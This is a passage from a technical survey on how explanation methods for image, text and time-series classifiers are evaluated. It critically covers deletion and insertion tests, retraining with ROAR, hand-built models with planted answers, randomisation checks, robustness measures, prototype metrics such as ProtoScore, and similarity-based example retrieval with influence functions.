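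Picard and colleagues try to prove this for linear models in general. With zeros, the best deletion order follows weight times input, which favours gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion (covering each part of the input in turn and recording the change). With noise, they conclude, the best order follows the weights alone, which favours the gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The second proof mistakenly adds noise with a positive mean, which raises the output most for the largest weights, so ranking by weight gives the worst deletion score. Subtracting the noise, as in the example above, repairs the proof. Their main conclusion, that the best order depends on the replacement value, holds either way.

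They then tested more than a dozen attribution methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For ResNet50 they used 14,000 explanations and eleven replacement values, including zero, average colours, noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled versions of the image's frequencies. For a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, they used 6,000 explanations and nine replacement values. On both networks, the methods' ranking by deletion changed a lot with the replacement value. Their ranking by insertion was much more stable on ResNet50 and slightly unstable on the transformer.

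The stability of insertion scores is less reassuring than it looks. Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the image was far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from more familiar images. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, so the method that gets the network away from that unfamiliar starting point fastest scores highest.

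Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area doesn't solve the problem. Blücher and colleagues proposed this difference as a more stable measure, but Picard and colleagues found that its rankings also changed when they included replacement values that remove more information. Møller and colleagues used the same difference to compare three methods on ConvNeXt, another image classifier, and got the same order with noise, zeros and blur. Their methods' scores were further apart (0.429, 0.266 and 0.138 with noise, for example), which probably explains the more stable order.

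A good replacement value should remove the information in a region without making the image unfamiliar. None of the eleven did both, and those that removed more information produced stranger images. Filling the gap with a realistic image generator can put the evidence back. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. If the test removes the snow, the generator fills the gap with new snow, and the output barely changes even though the explanation was right.

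Their own remedy is to make a replacement image for each network. An optimiser keeps the average frequency content of the training images and adjusts the rest until the activations just before the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible. The last layer then has almost nothing to base a prediction on. This image gave a better trade-off than the eleven standard choices, but that doesn't prove that the resulting ranking of methods is correct. The optimiser may also miss the best solution. Until someone tests the remedy against known answers, evaluators should report results for several replacement values and treat a ranking that changes with them as unsettled.

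### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a different solution, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The evaluator computes feature scores for every image in the training, validation and test data, replaces the top-scoring share of pixels in each, trains a new model from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the feature scores are judged to be. Because the new model is trained on images with missing pixels, the altered test images resemble its training data. In the example with the constant feature, replacing x3 with zero in every row and retraining would not reduce accuracy, so ROAR would correctly show that x3 is useless.

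One objection to retraining is that it tests what information remains in the data, while the explanation was about the original model. In the five-example data, x2 is always 1 − x1. If the evaluator removes x1 and retrains with an intercept, the new model 3 − 2·x2 fits the training data as well as the old one. Under ROAR, x1 would therefore count as unimportant, although setting it to zero lowers the original model's output for the query by 3. An evaluator can't tell from the change in accuracy after retraining whether the explanation is bad or the dataset has redundant features.

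Hooker and colleagues reported that many popular attribution methods did no better than random under ROAR. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues traced much of this result to negative scores. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so those with large negative scores stay in the data. Suppose a classifier treats whiskers as evidence for "cat" and therefore against "fox". After ROAR removes everything that counted towards "fox", the whiskers remain and still help a new model tell foxes from cars.

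A feature can even have a negative score for a class that it supports. Classifiers usually compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, then turn these into probabilities that add up to 1. If a feature raises the logit for "fox" from 0 to 1 and the logit for "cat" from 0 to 2, the probability of "fox" falls from 0.50 to 0.27. The negative score is correct, but the feature carries information about foxes, and ROAR leaves it in.

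Cai and colleagues propose several fixes. Ranking features by the absolute size of their scores means that features with large negative scores are removed too, but redundant features can still distort the result. Another option is to keep the top-ranked features and remove the rest, so that a good explanation need not include every useful feature in the data. The retrained model should then remain accurate, so higher accuracy is better. To save time and stay closer to the original model, they also replace full retraining with fine-tuning, which continues training from the existing weights. The fastest version updates only the last layer and, with 10% of the data and 10% of the training rounds, runs about 100 times faster than full retraining.

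On three small image datasets with 90% of the features removed, all three methods they tested did worse than random under ROAR. Integrated gradients came first on one dataset and last on another. When they kept the top features instead, integrated gradients came first on all three. They then combined two last-layer tests, one that keeps the top features and one that removes the features with the largest absolute scores. The area between the two accuracy curves shows how well a method separates useful from useless features:

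| Model and data | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Smoothed integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 | not tested |
| WideResNet, CIFAR10 | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 | not tested |
| EfficientNet, STL10 | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 | not tested |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 | 30.07 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 | 30.05 |

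Cai and colleagues take the success of integrated gradients as support for their tests, because theory led them to expect it. This reasoning is partly circular, because their tests replace removed features with the same value that integrated gradients use as a reference, which gives that method an advantage of the kind Picard and colleagues describe. The Swin result is better evidence that the tests can give unexpected results, since integrated gradients nearly failed there.

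One possible reason for that failure is cancellation. For f = (x1 − x2)² at (1, 1), integrated gradients from (0, 0) assign zero to both features, because the slope is zero all along the straight line between the two points. Yet setting either feature alone to zero raises the output from 0 to 1. Smoothed integrated gradients reveal such effects by adding noise to the points on the line.

Keeping the top-ranked features can also leak the class. The scores depend on the predicted class, so the outline of the kept pixels may reveal it even if the pixels themselves don't. Training a classifier on the outlines alone would show how much of the accuracy comes from them.

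### Models with a planted answer

Removal tests are indirect because nobody knows the correct explanation of a real network. A planted answer avoids this by building a known cause into the data or the model. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, wrote small neural networks by hand, each with one kind of behaviour, and compared attribution scores with the scores that the design implies. The table shows the mean squared error for five of these networks, where 0 is perfect:

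| Method | Weighted sum | Features that cancel | Features that interact | Meaningful zeros | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 3.287 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.352 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

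Every method in the table handles the weighted sum, so an evaluation that used only linear models would miss all the differences between them. "Meaningful zeros" are values such as a heart rate of 0, which is very important to a diagnosis. Gradient times input multiplies by that zero, so the feature gets a score of zero. In the network with cancelling features, the cancellation makes the internal gradients zero, so the gradient-based methods give both features a score of zero.

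Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values. Shapley value sampling does this by adding features in sampled orders, and KernelSHAP uses a weighted fit similar to LIME's. The large gap between them on cancelling features and logical OR therefore points to estimation error in KernelSHAP rather than a different definition of importance. An ordinary removal test would show only that one method did worse than the other.

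Tests with known answers can also expose faulty software. In one of the hand-built classifiers, some features add the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so their scores should be zero. DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activations with those for a reference input, had an average error of 62.9 as implemented in Captum, a popular software library. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a correction step in the wrong place. When they applied it to the logits, as DeepLIFT's inventors recommend, the error fell to 0.

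Lee and colleagues derived the answers by setting features to a reference value, usually zero, so the answers still depend on that value. A method that uses another reference value or divides joint effects differently can score lower without being wrong. Planting a cause in the data is also a weaker test than planting it in the model, because the trained model may use something else.

Their image experiment shows this. They pasted shapes onto textured backgrounds and trained networks to recognise the shapes. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, integrated gradients placed 95% of the score inside the shape for a convolutional network. When certain shapes usually came with certain backgrounds, the figure fell to 53%. The network had learned to use the background in the second case, so the lower figure doesn't mean the explanation was worse.

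For text, they fine-tuned a small version of the language model Llama to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. On the version that did this most reliably, removing one word at a time put all of the score on the trigger, whereas integrated gradients put only 4% there. Integrated gradients may have done so badly because it follows a straight line between two words, passing through points that don't correspond to any word. On a less reliable version, no method put more than 8% of the score on the trigger. Lee and colleagues warn that success on hand-built networks doesn't guarantee success on real ones. Failure is more informative, because it gives reason to doubt a method if it gets a simple known case wrong and the error can't be explained.

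### Randomising the model

The randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), doesn't require a known correct explanation. The evaluator replaces the trained weights with random ones, often layer by layer, computes the explanation again for the same input and compares the two. If the explanation barely changes, it can't depend much on what the model learned. An edge detector would fail this test because its output doesn't depend on the weights. In a related version, the evaluator trains a model on random labels, so the model has nothing real to learn about the classes.

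Passing the test is only weak evidence that a method is correct. Suppose random weights of 0.5 and 2 replace the weights 3 and 1 in the five-example model. The gradient changes from (3, 1) to (0.5, 2) and passes. A faulty method that swaps the two scores would also pass, because its scores would change from (1, 3) to (2, 0.5). Scores drawn at random would pass too.

Møller and colleagues measured the rank correlation between explanations before and after randomisation, averaged over four image classifiers. It was 0.016 for integrated gradients, 0.051 for their own method, Ra-NEM, and 0.075 for the gradient. Explanations that were pure noise would also score near 0, so these small differences don't show which method is most faithful.

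Failing the randomisation test does not always mean that a method is faulty. If the replacement value is zero, a black pixel has no effect in any model, because replacing it changes nothing. Gradient times input correctly gives that pixel a score of zero before and after randomisation, so the two maps of a mostly black image can look alike. The test is best at detecting methods that ignore the model altogether.

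### Robustness

Robustness metrics, such as the sensitivity measure of Yeh and colleagues, give better scores to explanations that change little when the input changes slightly. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that two inputs can look alike to a person and still be very different to the model. In one example, the model misclassified about half of the altered copies of an image when random noise of up to 0.05 was added to each pixel, and 85% when the noise was up to 0.06. If the model's behaviour changes that much, a faithful explanation should change too.

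They therefore compare explanations only for inputs that are close and also receive a similar output:

OSR(x) = E[‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖], with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ρ and |f(x̃) − f(x)| ≤ δ

Here φ(x) is the list of feature scores, x̃ is a nearby input, f is the logit of the predicted class, and ρ and δ limit the differences. Lower values are better. An image generator trained for each explained image produces the nearby inputs. Training takes about 46 seconds for a small photograph and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

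To test the new measure, Kiourti and colleagues trained a good and a poor model on each of three image datasets. On CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the good model was 83.9% accurate and the poor one 56.9%. The older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last on the good model but fourth on the poor one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order on both. Kiourti and colleagues consider this an advantage because a measure of explanation methods shouldn't depend on how well the model was trained.

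A stable ranking can still be wrong, and a model can give two inputs the same output for different reasons. In the original five-example model, the inputs (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.7) both give an output of 4. Gradient times input gives scores of (3, 1) for the first and (3.3, 0.7) for the second. Both pairs of scores are accurate, but the new measure counts the difference between them as a lack of robustness.

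The results also show why robustness can't replace faithfulness. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest faithfulness correlation, which Kiourti and colleagues call fidelity. SmoothGrad averages over noisy inputs, which can obscure what is specific to the query.

### Optimising the metric itself

A search for the best deletion score on F, the model with the constant feature, would rank x3 first because setting it to zero lowers the output most. That ranking would score well but wouldn't show how F tells real cases apart. Cai and colleagues cite Wang and Wang (2024) for the general point that an optimiser can find a removal order that maximises the change in output without describing how the model normally works.

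Møller and colleagues optimised the deletion and insertion curves directly, and they present this as a strength of Ra-NEM. During training, they replaced pixels with zeros, a blur or noise. The main evaluation used two of the same replacements, zeros for deletion and a blur for insertion. On ResNet50, Ra-NEM scored 0.607 for insertion area minus deletion area, ahead of RISE at 0.568 and integrated gradients at 0.397.

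The results suggest that Ra-NEM did more than memorise the effects of particular replacement values. On ConvNeXt, a version trained only with noise scored 0.465 when tested with zeros and blur, almost matching the 0.468 scored by a version trained with all three. But optimisation does not guarantee the best score. On VGG16, an older image classifier, Ra-NEM came fifth with 0.395, well behind RISE at 0.532.

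But a network that learns to find influential pixels under three kinds of replacement may still rely on something all three share, such as the model's response to incomplete images. Ra-NEM also did best on a measure of how little of the image has to change before the predicted class does. On ResNet50, changing 16.8% of the image was enough, against 24.2% for RISE. That test again replaces pixels with zeros, so it isn't fully independent. Testing on a hand-built model with a known correct explanation, or with a replacement value not used in training, would give stronger evidence.

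### Overlap with regions that people marked

Comparing a heatmap with the region that an expert considers relevant measures localisation, a form of plausibility, which can improve without any clear gain in faithfulness. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) used two methods to train ResNet-50 networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. Radiologists had outlined the tumours, but neither method used the outlines.

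One set of networks had ordinary training. The other had an extra objective that rewarded consistent heatmaps: if the image was flipped or cropped, its heatmap had to change in the same way. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which combines the network's late feature maps according to their gradients. Akter and colleagues split the data five ways by patient and averaged the results:

| Measure | Better if | Ordinary training | Extra objective |
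|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring pixel lies in the tumour | Higher | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of total score inside the tumour | Higher | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion | Higher | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (IROF) | Higher | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both overlap measures improved clearly, but the faithfulness tests gave mixed results. Insertion got better, deletion got worse and the region test stayed the same. The differences in insertion and deletion are no larger than the variation between the five splits. The study covers one dataset, one attribution method and one random seed, so it doesn't show that such training generally fails to improve faithfulness. It also compares explanations of different networks, which may respond differently to missing pixels regardless of the quality of their heatmaps.

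For pituitary tumours, both sets of networks were over 94% accurate, yet the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. The networks may have used information from outside the tumour. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the tumour types in this dataset can be predicted from other parts of the image, including clues from the choice of slice. If so, an accurate heatmap would point outside the tumour, and an evaluator who rewards overlap would mark down the explanation that reveals the problem.

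### Artefacts and their controls

| Artefact | How it shows in the results | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | A blank image gets a confident prediction, or removing an uninformative feature changes the output sharply | Run the model on the replacement alone and measure each altered input's distance from the training data |
| Replacement value that favours one method | The ranking of methods changes with the replacement value | Repeat the test with several values, including some that no tested method uses as its reference |
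| Generated filling that restores the evidence | Very different removals give nearly the same output | Use a replacement that doesn't depend on the image |
| Redundant features in a retraining test | Accuracy survives retraining, although the original model's output falls | Keep the top features instead, or fine-tune only the last layer |
| Negative scores left in the data by ROAR | Established methods do worse than random | Rank by absolute score, or keep the top features |
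| Outline that reveals the class | Accuracy stays high with very few pixels | Train a classifier on the outlines alone |
| Faulty software or poor estimation | Features with no effect get scores, or two estimators of the same quantity disagree | Test on a hand-built model with a planted answer |
| Explanation that ignores the model | The heatmap stays the same when the weights change | Randomisation test |
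| Unstable model mistaken for an unstable explanation | The robustness ranking changes with the model's accuracy | Compare only inputs that receive similar outputs, and report faithfulness separately |
| Explanation optimised for the metric | High scores on the metric used in training, but ordinary scores elsewhere | Use a planted answer or a replacement value absent from training |
| Localisation mistaken for faithfulness | Overlap with marked regions rises while removal tests disagree | Report overlap and removal results separately, and check whether other parts of the input predict the label |

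## Testing prototypes and similar examples

Before testing prototypes or similar examples, an evaluator has to choose a measure of how well a prototype represents its group, or of how similarly the model treats the example and the query. That choice strongly affects which method looks best.

### Non-representativeness and diversity

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez proposed two measures for a set E of N examples that explains a prediction y*:

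Non-representativeness = (1/N) · Σ loss(y*, f(x)), for x in E

Diversity = (1/2N) · Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ), for pairs of different examples in E

Here d is a distance between inputs. Low non-representativeness means the model's outputs for the examples are close to the prediction they explain. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez treat non-representativeness mainly as a measure of faithfulness. High diversity means the examples differ widely, which should stop people from inferring rules that are too narrow.

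In their experiment with rotated handwritten digits, the network was 92% accurate. With six prototypes per digit, the averages over the ten digits were:

| Algorithm | Non-representativeness (lower is better) | Diversity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| K-medoids | 0.04 | 8.81 |
| MMD-critic | 0.30 | 9.59 |
| ProtoDash | 0.70 | 11.01 |

They recommend K-medoids for faithful explanations with few examples and ProtoDash for general explanations. If the loss is cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the class), the first column corresponds to typical probabilities of 96%, 74% and 50%.

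ProtoDash's mean loss of 0.70 may be less of a fault than it looks. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez took its prototypes as a sign that the network may confuse some 7s with 2s and some 4s with 5s. A single misread digit is enough to produce this mean. If the network gives the right class a probability of 1.5%, the loss is 4.2, and the mean over six prototypes is 0.7 even if the other five have zero loss. That digit might be the most useful of the six because it shows where the network fails. Publishing each prototype's loss as well as the mean would distinguish this case from one in which the network is unsure about all six digits.

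A useless explanation can also score well on non-representativeness. Six near-copies of one handwritten 4, which the network recognises with 99% confidence, score 0.01. This is better than any of the three algorithms scored, but the copies show only one way of writing a 4.

Diversity would expose the copies, but it also rises with the number of examples. N examples form N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so if the sum covers all of them, the formula equals (N − 1)/2 times the mean distance. (If each pair counts once, it is half of that.) For six prototypes the factor is 2.5, so the K-medoids score of 8.81 corresponds to a mean distance of about 3.5. Twelve prototypes with the same mean distance would score 19.4. Diversity scores are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size. *ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by reporting average distances, one for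 prototypes of the same class and one for prototypes of different classes.

Since d compares inputs, diversity doesn't involve the model. If d compares pixels, an upright 4 and the same 4 turned on its side count as very different examples, even if the network responds to both in the same way.

Neither measure captures influence. In the five-example model, A and B both have a non-representativeness of (4 − 3)² = 1 with squared loss, although A lowers the prediction and B raises it.

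### Checking what the prototypes leave out

Both formulas ignore the members of the group that the algorithm did not pick. Three other measures take them into account.

Coverage is the average similarity between each member of the group and its closest prototype:

Coverage = (1/n) · Σ max sim(x, p), where x runs over all n members and the maximum is over the prototypes p

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which gave MMD-critic its name, checks whether the prototypes have the same mix as the group:

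MMD² = mean sim(x, x′) − 2 · mean sim(x, p) + mean sim(p, p′)

The means run over all pairs of members, all pairs of a member and a prototype, and all pairs of prototypes. A value of 0 is best.

Nearest-prototype accuracy measures how often an input's nearest prototype belongs to the right class, and it requires prototypes for every class. The right class can be either the true label or the model's prediction, but only agreement with the model's prediction is evidence of how well the prototypes explain the model.

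Suppose a network classifies ten images as the digit 4, eight with an open top and two with a closed top. Two images have similarity 1 if they share a style and 0 if they don't, and distance is 1 minus similarity. A single prototype for the digit 9 has similarity 0.5 to the closed-topped 4s and 0 to the open-topped ones.

| Prototypes for 4 | Diversity | Coverage | MMD² | Agreement with the network |
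|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 open | 0 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 80% |
| 1 open, 1 closed | 0.5 | 1 | 0.18 | 100% |
| 4 open, 1 closed | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 open, 2 closed | 1.2 | 1 | 0.08 | 100% |

With only two prototypes, coverage and MMD rank the choices differently. One prototype of each style scores better on coverage, because neither style is left out. Two open-topped 4s score better on MMD, because a closed-topped one would make up half of the set while its style accounts for a fifth of the group. With five prototypes, four open-topped and one closed-topped score well on both measures. Three open-topped and two closed-topped still score higher on diversity, but that set overstates how common the closed-topped style is.

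So coverage is the better choice if the explanation is supposed to reveal unusual cases, and MMD is better if people will judge from the prototypes how common each style is. Nearest-prototype accuracy can show that a gap in the prototypes leads to mistakes. Here, someone who has seen only open-topped 4s would take the other two for 9s.

All three depend on the similarity measure. If it compares raw pixels, coverage and MMD describe the dataset and would be the same for any model that puts the same images in the group. If it compares the network's internal activations, they also depend on how the model represents those images. The evaluator should also use a similarity measure that none of the tested algorithms used for selection. K-medoids minimises the distance from each member to its nearest prototype and MMD-critic minimises MMD, so each has an advantage on the measure it optimises.

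### ProtoScore

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, combined nine criteria into a benchmark called ProtoScore. They adapted seven from an existing list of twelve desirable properties of explanations and added two. The benchmark is for models with a latent space, an internal representation that compresses each input into a few numbers. The k-means algorithm first divides each class's data into clusters in this space. All scores are meant to range from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

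| Criterion | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of data points that the model puts in the same class as their prototype |
| Consistency | Closeness of the prototypes from repeated training runs |
| Continuity | Closeness of the prototypes assigned to an input before and after adding slight noise |
| Contrastivity | Mean distance between prototypes |
| Covariate complexity | Whether prototypes are close to their own cluster and far from the others |
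| Compactness | e^(−0.08(M − 1)) for M prototypes, so 0.79 for four |
| Confidence | Closeness of the data points to their nearest prototypes |
| Input completeness | Share of clusters with a prototype closer to the centre than the average member is |
| Cohesion of latent space | How clearly the clusters separate, regardless of the prototypes |

Correctness is similar to nearest-prototype accuracy measured against the model's predictions, and input completeness is coverage counted in clusters. The total is the unweighted average of all nine scores.

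Monke and colleagues compared two prototype methods, MAP and MSP, on six time-series datasets, including heartbeats, engine noise, semiconductor sensor readings and the brightness of stars. MAP runs k-means in the latent space and works with any classifier, while MSP learns its prototypes together with the classifier. On the heartbeat dataset, ECG200, five versions of MAP had total scores between 0.65 and 0.68, and five versions of MSP had total scores between 0.56 and 0.64.

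Three of the MSP versions had a perfect Correctness of 1.00, which Monke and colleagues count as a strength. But a classifier that puts every heartbeat in the same class also scores 1.00, because every data point then agrees with every prototype. One of the three versions was trained for only one round, and its classifier's loss was 0.64, about what a classifier would get by giving every heartbeat a two-thirds chance of being normal, the share of normal heartbeats in the data. Its perfect score may therefore mean only that it had learned almost nothing. Evaluators should always report Correctness with the number of inputs that the model assigns to each class.

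The total can also hide a failure. On FordA, a two-class set of engine recordings, one version of MAP had a total of 0.61 but a Correctness of 0.47, so the model put more than half of the recordings in a different class from their prototypes. On SAWSINE, an artificial dataset, the version of MAP with the least training had a Correctness of 0.74, and its nine scores average 0.75 (the published total of 0.78 seems to be a slip). Another version had a lower total, 0.73, despite a Correctness of 0.99. Monke and colleagues warn that a high total can mask such weaknesses and suggest letting users set the weights. Reporting the nine scores without the total would be safer, because compactness can't make up for prototypes that the model classifies differently from the cases they represent.

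Some of the scores also depend on the scale of the latent space. Consistency, continuity and confidence are calculated as e^(−distance). If every distance doubled, a score of 0.61 would drop to 0.37, even though the prototypes and the data kept the same arrangement. This matters for the comparison because MAP's latent space had 20 dimensions on most datasets and MSP's had 4.

Input completeness also depends on the clustering. When Monke and colleagues added noise to 3% of the SAWSINE data, the score of one MSP model fell from 0.33 to 0.11. The model and its prototypes had not changed, but k-means divided the altered data into different clusters, and the prototypes now represented one cluster in nine instead of one in three.

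SAWSINE consists of noisy copies of four known shapes. Monke and colleagues decided against comparing the prototypes with those shapes because this would compare the explanation with the data rather than with the model. If a model has learned the shapes badly, prototypes that accurately represent the model will differ from the true shapes.

### Whether people want diverse examples

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez value diversity because research on human reasoning suggests that people prefer broad explanations. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, tested how people choose examples themselves. They showed 24 adults three invented species of alien. The members of each species varied continuously from one extreme form to another. Participants picked one, two or three members to teach a newcomer what the species looks like.

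With one pick, the most common choice was the midpoint of the series (26.4% of trials), followed by the two ends (12.5% each). With two picks, the most common choice was both ends, and with three it was both ends and the middle. The chosen examples were also further apart than chance would explain. With three picks, they spanned about 91% of the series on average, compared with 57% for random choices.

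Qiu and colleagues then applied four selection rules to the same images, using the internal features of a vision transformer. The table shows how much each rule's picks differed from the participants' picks, averaged over two measures: distance from the midpoint and distance from each other.

| Selection rule | Error with two picks | Error with three picks |
|---|---|---|
| Most typical members, each judged separately | 0.425 | 0.517 |
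| Coverage | 0.117 | 0.033 |
| Diversity | 0.180 | 0.039 |
| Coverage plus diversity | 0.063 | 0.040 |

Like non-representativeness, the worst rule judges each example separately, so it picks several that look almost the same, which people clearly don't do. Diversity alone is much closer to human choices but, with two picks, does worse than either rule that includes coverage. With three picks, these three rules are too close to separate. When Qiu and colleagues used features from ResNet-50 instead, coverage alone was best for two picks (0.092), ahead of the combination (0.143) and diversity (0.246).

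People seem to want some diversity, but as a way of showing the whole category. An evaluator who rewards the largest possible distances would favour oddities that participants might not have chosen. The evidence is limited because the participants were choosing examples of a species, not trying to understand a model. Qiu and colleagues also didn't test whether newcomers learned more from the popular choices, so the study is about what people consider a good example and can't show which examples work best.

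### Similar examples and the same-class rule

An explanation by similar example pairs a training example with the query, so an evaluator can check whether the two belong together. Hanawa and colleagues proposed two simple tests of this in what they describe as the first empirical comparison of its kind. One of them, the identical-class test, requires the most similar training example to have the class that the model predicted for the query. They argue that an explanation such as "this is a cat because it resembles this dog" makes no sense to users.

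The identical-subclass test is stricter. Hanawa and colleagues merged the original classes at random into two new ones and trained the model on those. If cats and frogs both belong to the new class A, the most similar example for a cat should still be a cat. The test includes only queries that the model classified correctly.

They ran both tests on two image datasets, two text datasets and two tables, with logistic regression and neural networks, and repeated each experiment ten times with 500 queries. They also ran the randomisation test, which here checks whether the ranking of the training examples changes when the model's weights are random. The numbers below are the shares of queries that passed, averaged over datasets and models:

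| Similarity measure | Identical class | Identical subclass | Randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | 0.615 | 0.644 | Failed |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | 0.888 | 0.636 | Passed |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | 0.871 | 0.738 | Failed |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | 0.579 | 0.284 | Failed |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 | Passed |
| Relative influence function | 0.779 | 0.659 | Passed |
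| Dot product of gradients | 0.701 | 0.403 | Passed |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.996 | 0.753 | Passed |

Hanawa and colleagues concluded that only the cosine of gradients met all their minimal requirements, and they recommended it. This measure compares the directions of the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights, ignoring their lengths. The study's largest network had 2.2 million parameters, so its ranking of the measures is now mainly of historical interest, but how the measures failed is still instructive.

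The pass mark for the randomisation test was generous. The cosine of the last hidden layer passed even though, on one of the tables, its rankings from the trained and random networks had a correlation of 0.60. The cosine of all hidden layers failed because of correlations of 0.77 and 0.78 on two datasets, but on a larger image network its correlation was 0.02. A single verdict for each measure does not show how much the result depends on the model.

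Raw-input distance doesn't use the model, yet it passed the class test for 93% of queries on handwritten digits with a neural network. In one published example, the query is a headline about a poll with Kerry ahead in California. The cosine of gradients and the cosine of raw inputs both retrieve the same headline, about a poll with Bush two points ahead of Kerry. That headline seems an excellent explanation, even though the raw inputs alone are enough to find it.

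The cosine of gradients also has some weak results that don't show in the averages. On the colour photographs of CIFAR10, it passed the subclass test for 54% of queries with the larger network, compared with 71% for the cosine of all hidden layers. The cosine of gradients does worse still when an explanation consists of several examples. With a smaller network on the same photographs, the ten most similar examples all had the right class for 92% of queries, but all had the right subclass for only 1%.

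A low subclass score is hard to interpret, however, because a network trained only to separate class A from class B has little reason to distinguish cats from frogs if both are in the same class. If it treats them alike, a frog image is a faithful explanation of its prediction for a cat image. Hanawa and colleagues plotted the networks' internal activations to check for this. They found fairly clear groups for the digits and one of the text datasets, but only vague ones for CIFAR10 and the news articles. Some of the failures on those two datasets may therefore accurately reflect how the network treated the subclasses.

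### Why influence functions do badly

In the Kerry example, the influence function retrieves a headline about a Greek judo athlete who died after falling from a balcony. Hanawa and colleagues traced such choices to the length of the gradients. The influence function can be written as a dot product:

R(query, z) = ‖a‖ · ‖b‖ · cos(a, b)

Here a and b are the loss gradients of the query and the training example, rescaled by the curvature of the loss. If b points in nearly the same direction as a, with a cosine of 0.9 and a length of 1, the training example scores 0.9‖a‖. An example with a cosine of 0.1 and a length of 20 scores 2‖a‖ and ranks higher. A few training examples had very long gradients, and the influence function repeatedly selected them for queries of any class. In logistic regression, an unscaled gradient is long if the model fits the example badly or the input values are large,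 so examples with long gradients tend to be unusual.

The relative influence function replaces the dot product with a cosine, which removes the effect of gradient length. This raised the average score on the class test from 0.372 to 0.779. On the news articles, with a neural network, the score rose from 0.24 to 1.00. But on CIFAR10 it rose only from 0.10 to 0.12, and random choices among ten equally common classes would score 0.10. Gradient length therefore can't fully explain the low score on CIFAR10. A poor estimate of the curvature is one possible cause.

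The class tests show that influence scores are a poor way to find examples that look similar, but none of this shows that influence functions estimate influence badly. An unusual example can have a large effect on many predictions, and a method that looks for influence should then keep returning it. Only retraining can show whether the estimated effects are real.

### What a same-class rule can hide

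The cosine of gradients does so well on the class test partly because it uses the answer. The loss gradient of a training example depends on its label. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that the measure splits into two factors:

R(query, z) = cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′)

The vector r contains the predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the probability of the labelled class. The query's label is the class the model predicts for it. If two examples have the same label, cos(r, r′) can't be negative, but it is often negative if their labels differ.

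Suppose a model gives a query photograph probabilities of 0.8 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.1 for frog, so r = (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and the training data contain the same photograph mislabelled as a dog. The mislabelled copy's vector is (0.8, −0.9, 0.1), and its similarity to the query is −0.81, although cos(x, x′) is 1. A photograph of another cat that barely resembles the query, with cos(x, x′) = 0.3, gets a similarity of about 0.3 if the model splits the rest of its probability equally between dog and frog. The measure therefore ranks this photograph far above the identical one, even though the model necessarily gives the identical one the same probabilities as the query.

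The same thing happens in the five-example model. A and B have the same input and the same output of 3, but their targets are 2 and 4. Their loss gradients are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so their cosine is −1, the lowest possible value.

With only two classes, cos(r, r′) is 1 for examples with the same label and −1 for the others. This makes the class test easy to pass but doesn't help find the right subclass, because all examples in the merged class get the same value. Hanawa and colleagues found this in their experiments, where this factor alone did no better than chance on the subclass test.

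The weakness of the class test is clearest in their results for a logistic regression that was right only 35% of the time on CIFAR10. The cosine of gradients passed the test for this model with a score of 1.00, so even each wrong prediction came with a training example that appeared to support it. If the model calls a frog a cat, the explanation must show a cat to pass the test, and the user sees what looks like supporting evidence instead of a reason for doubt.

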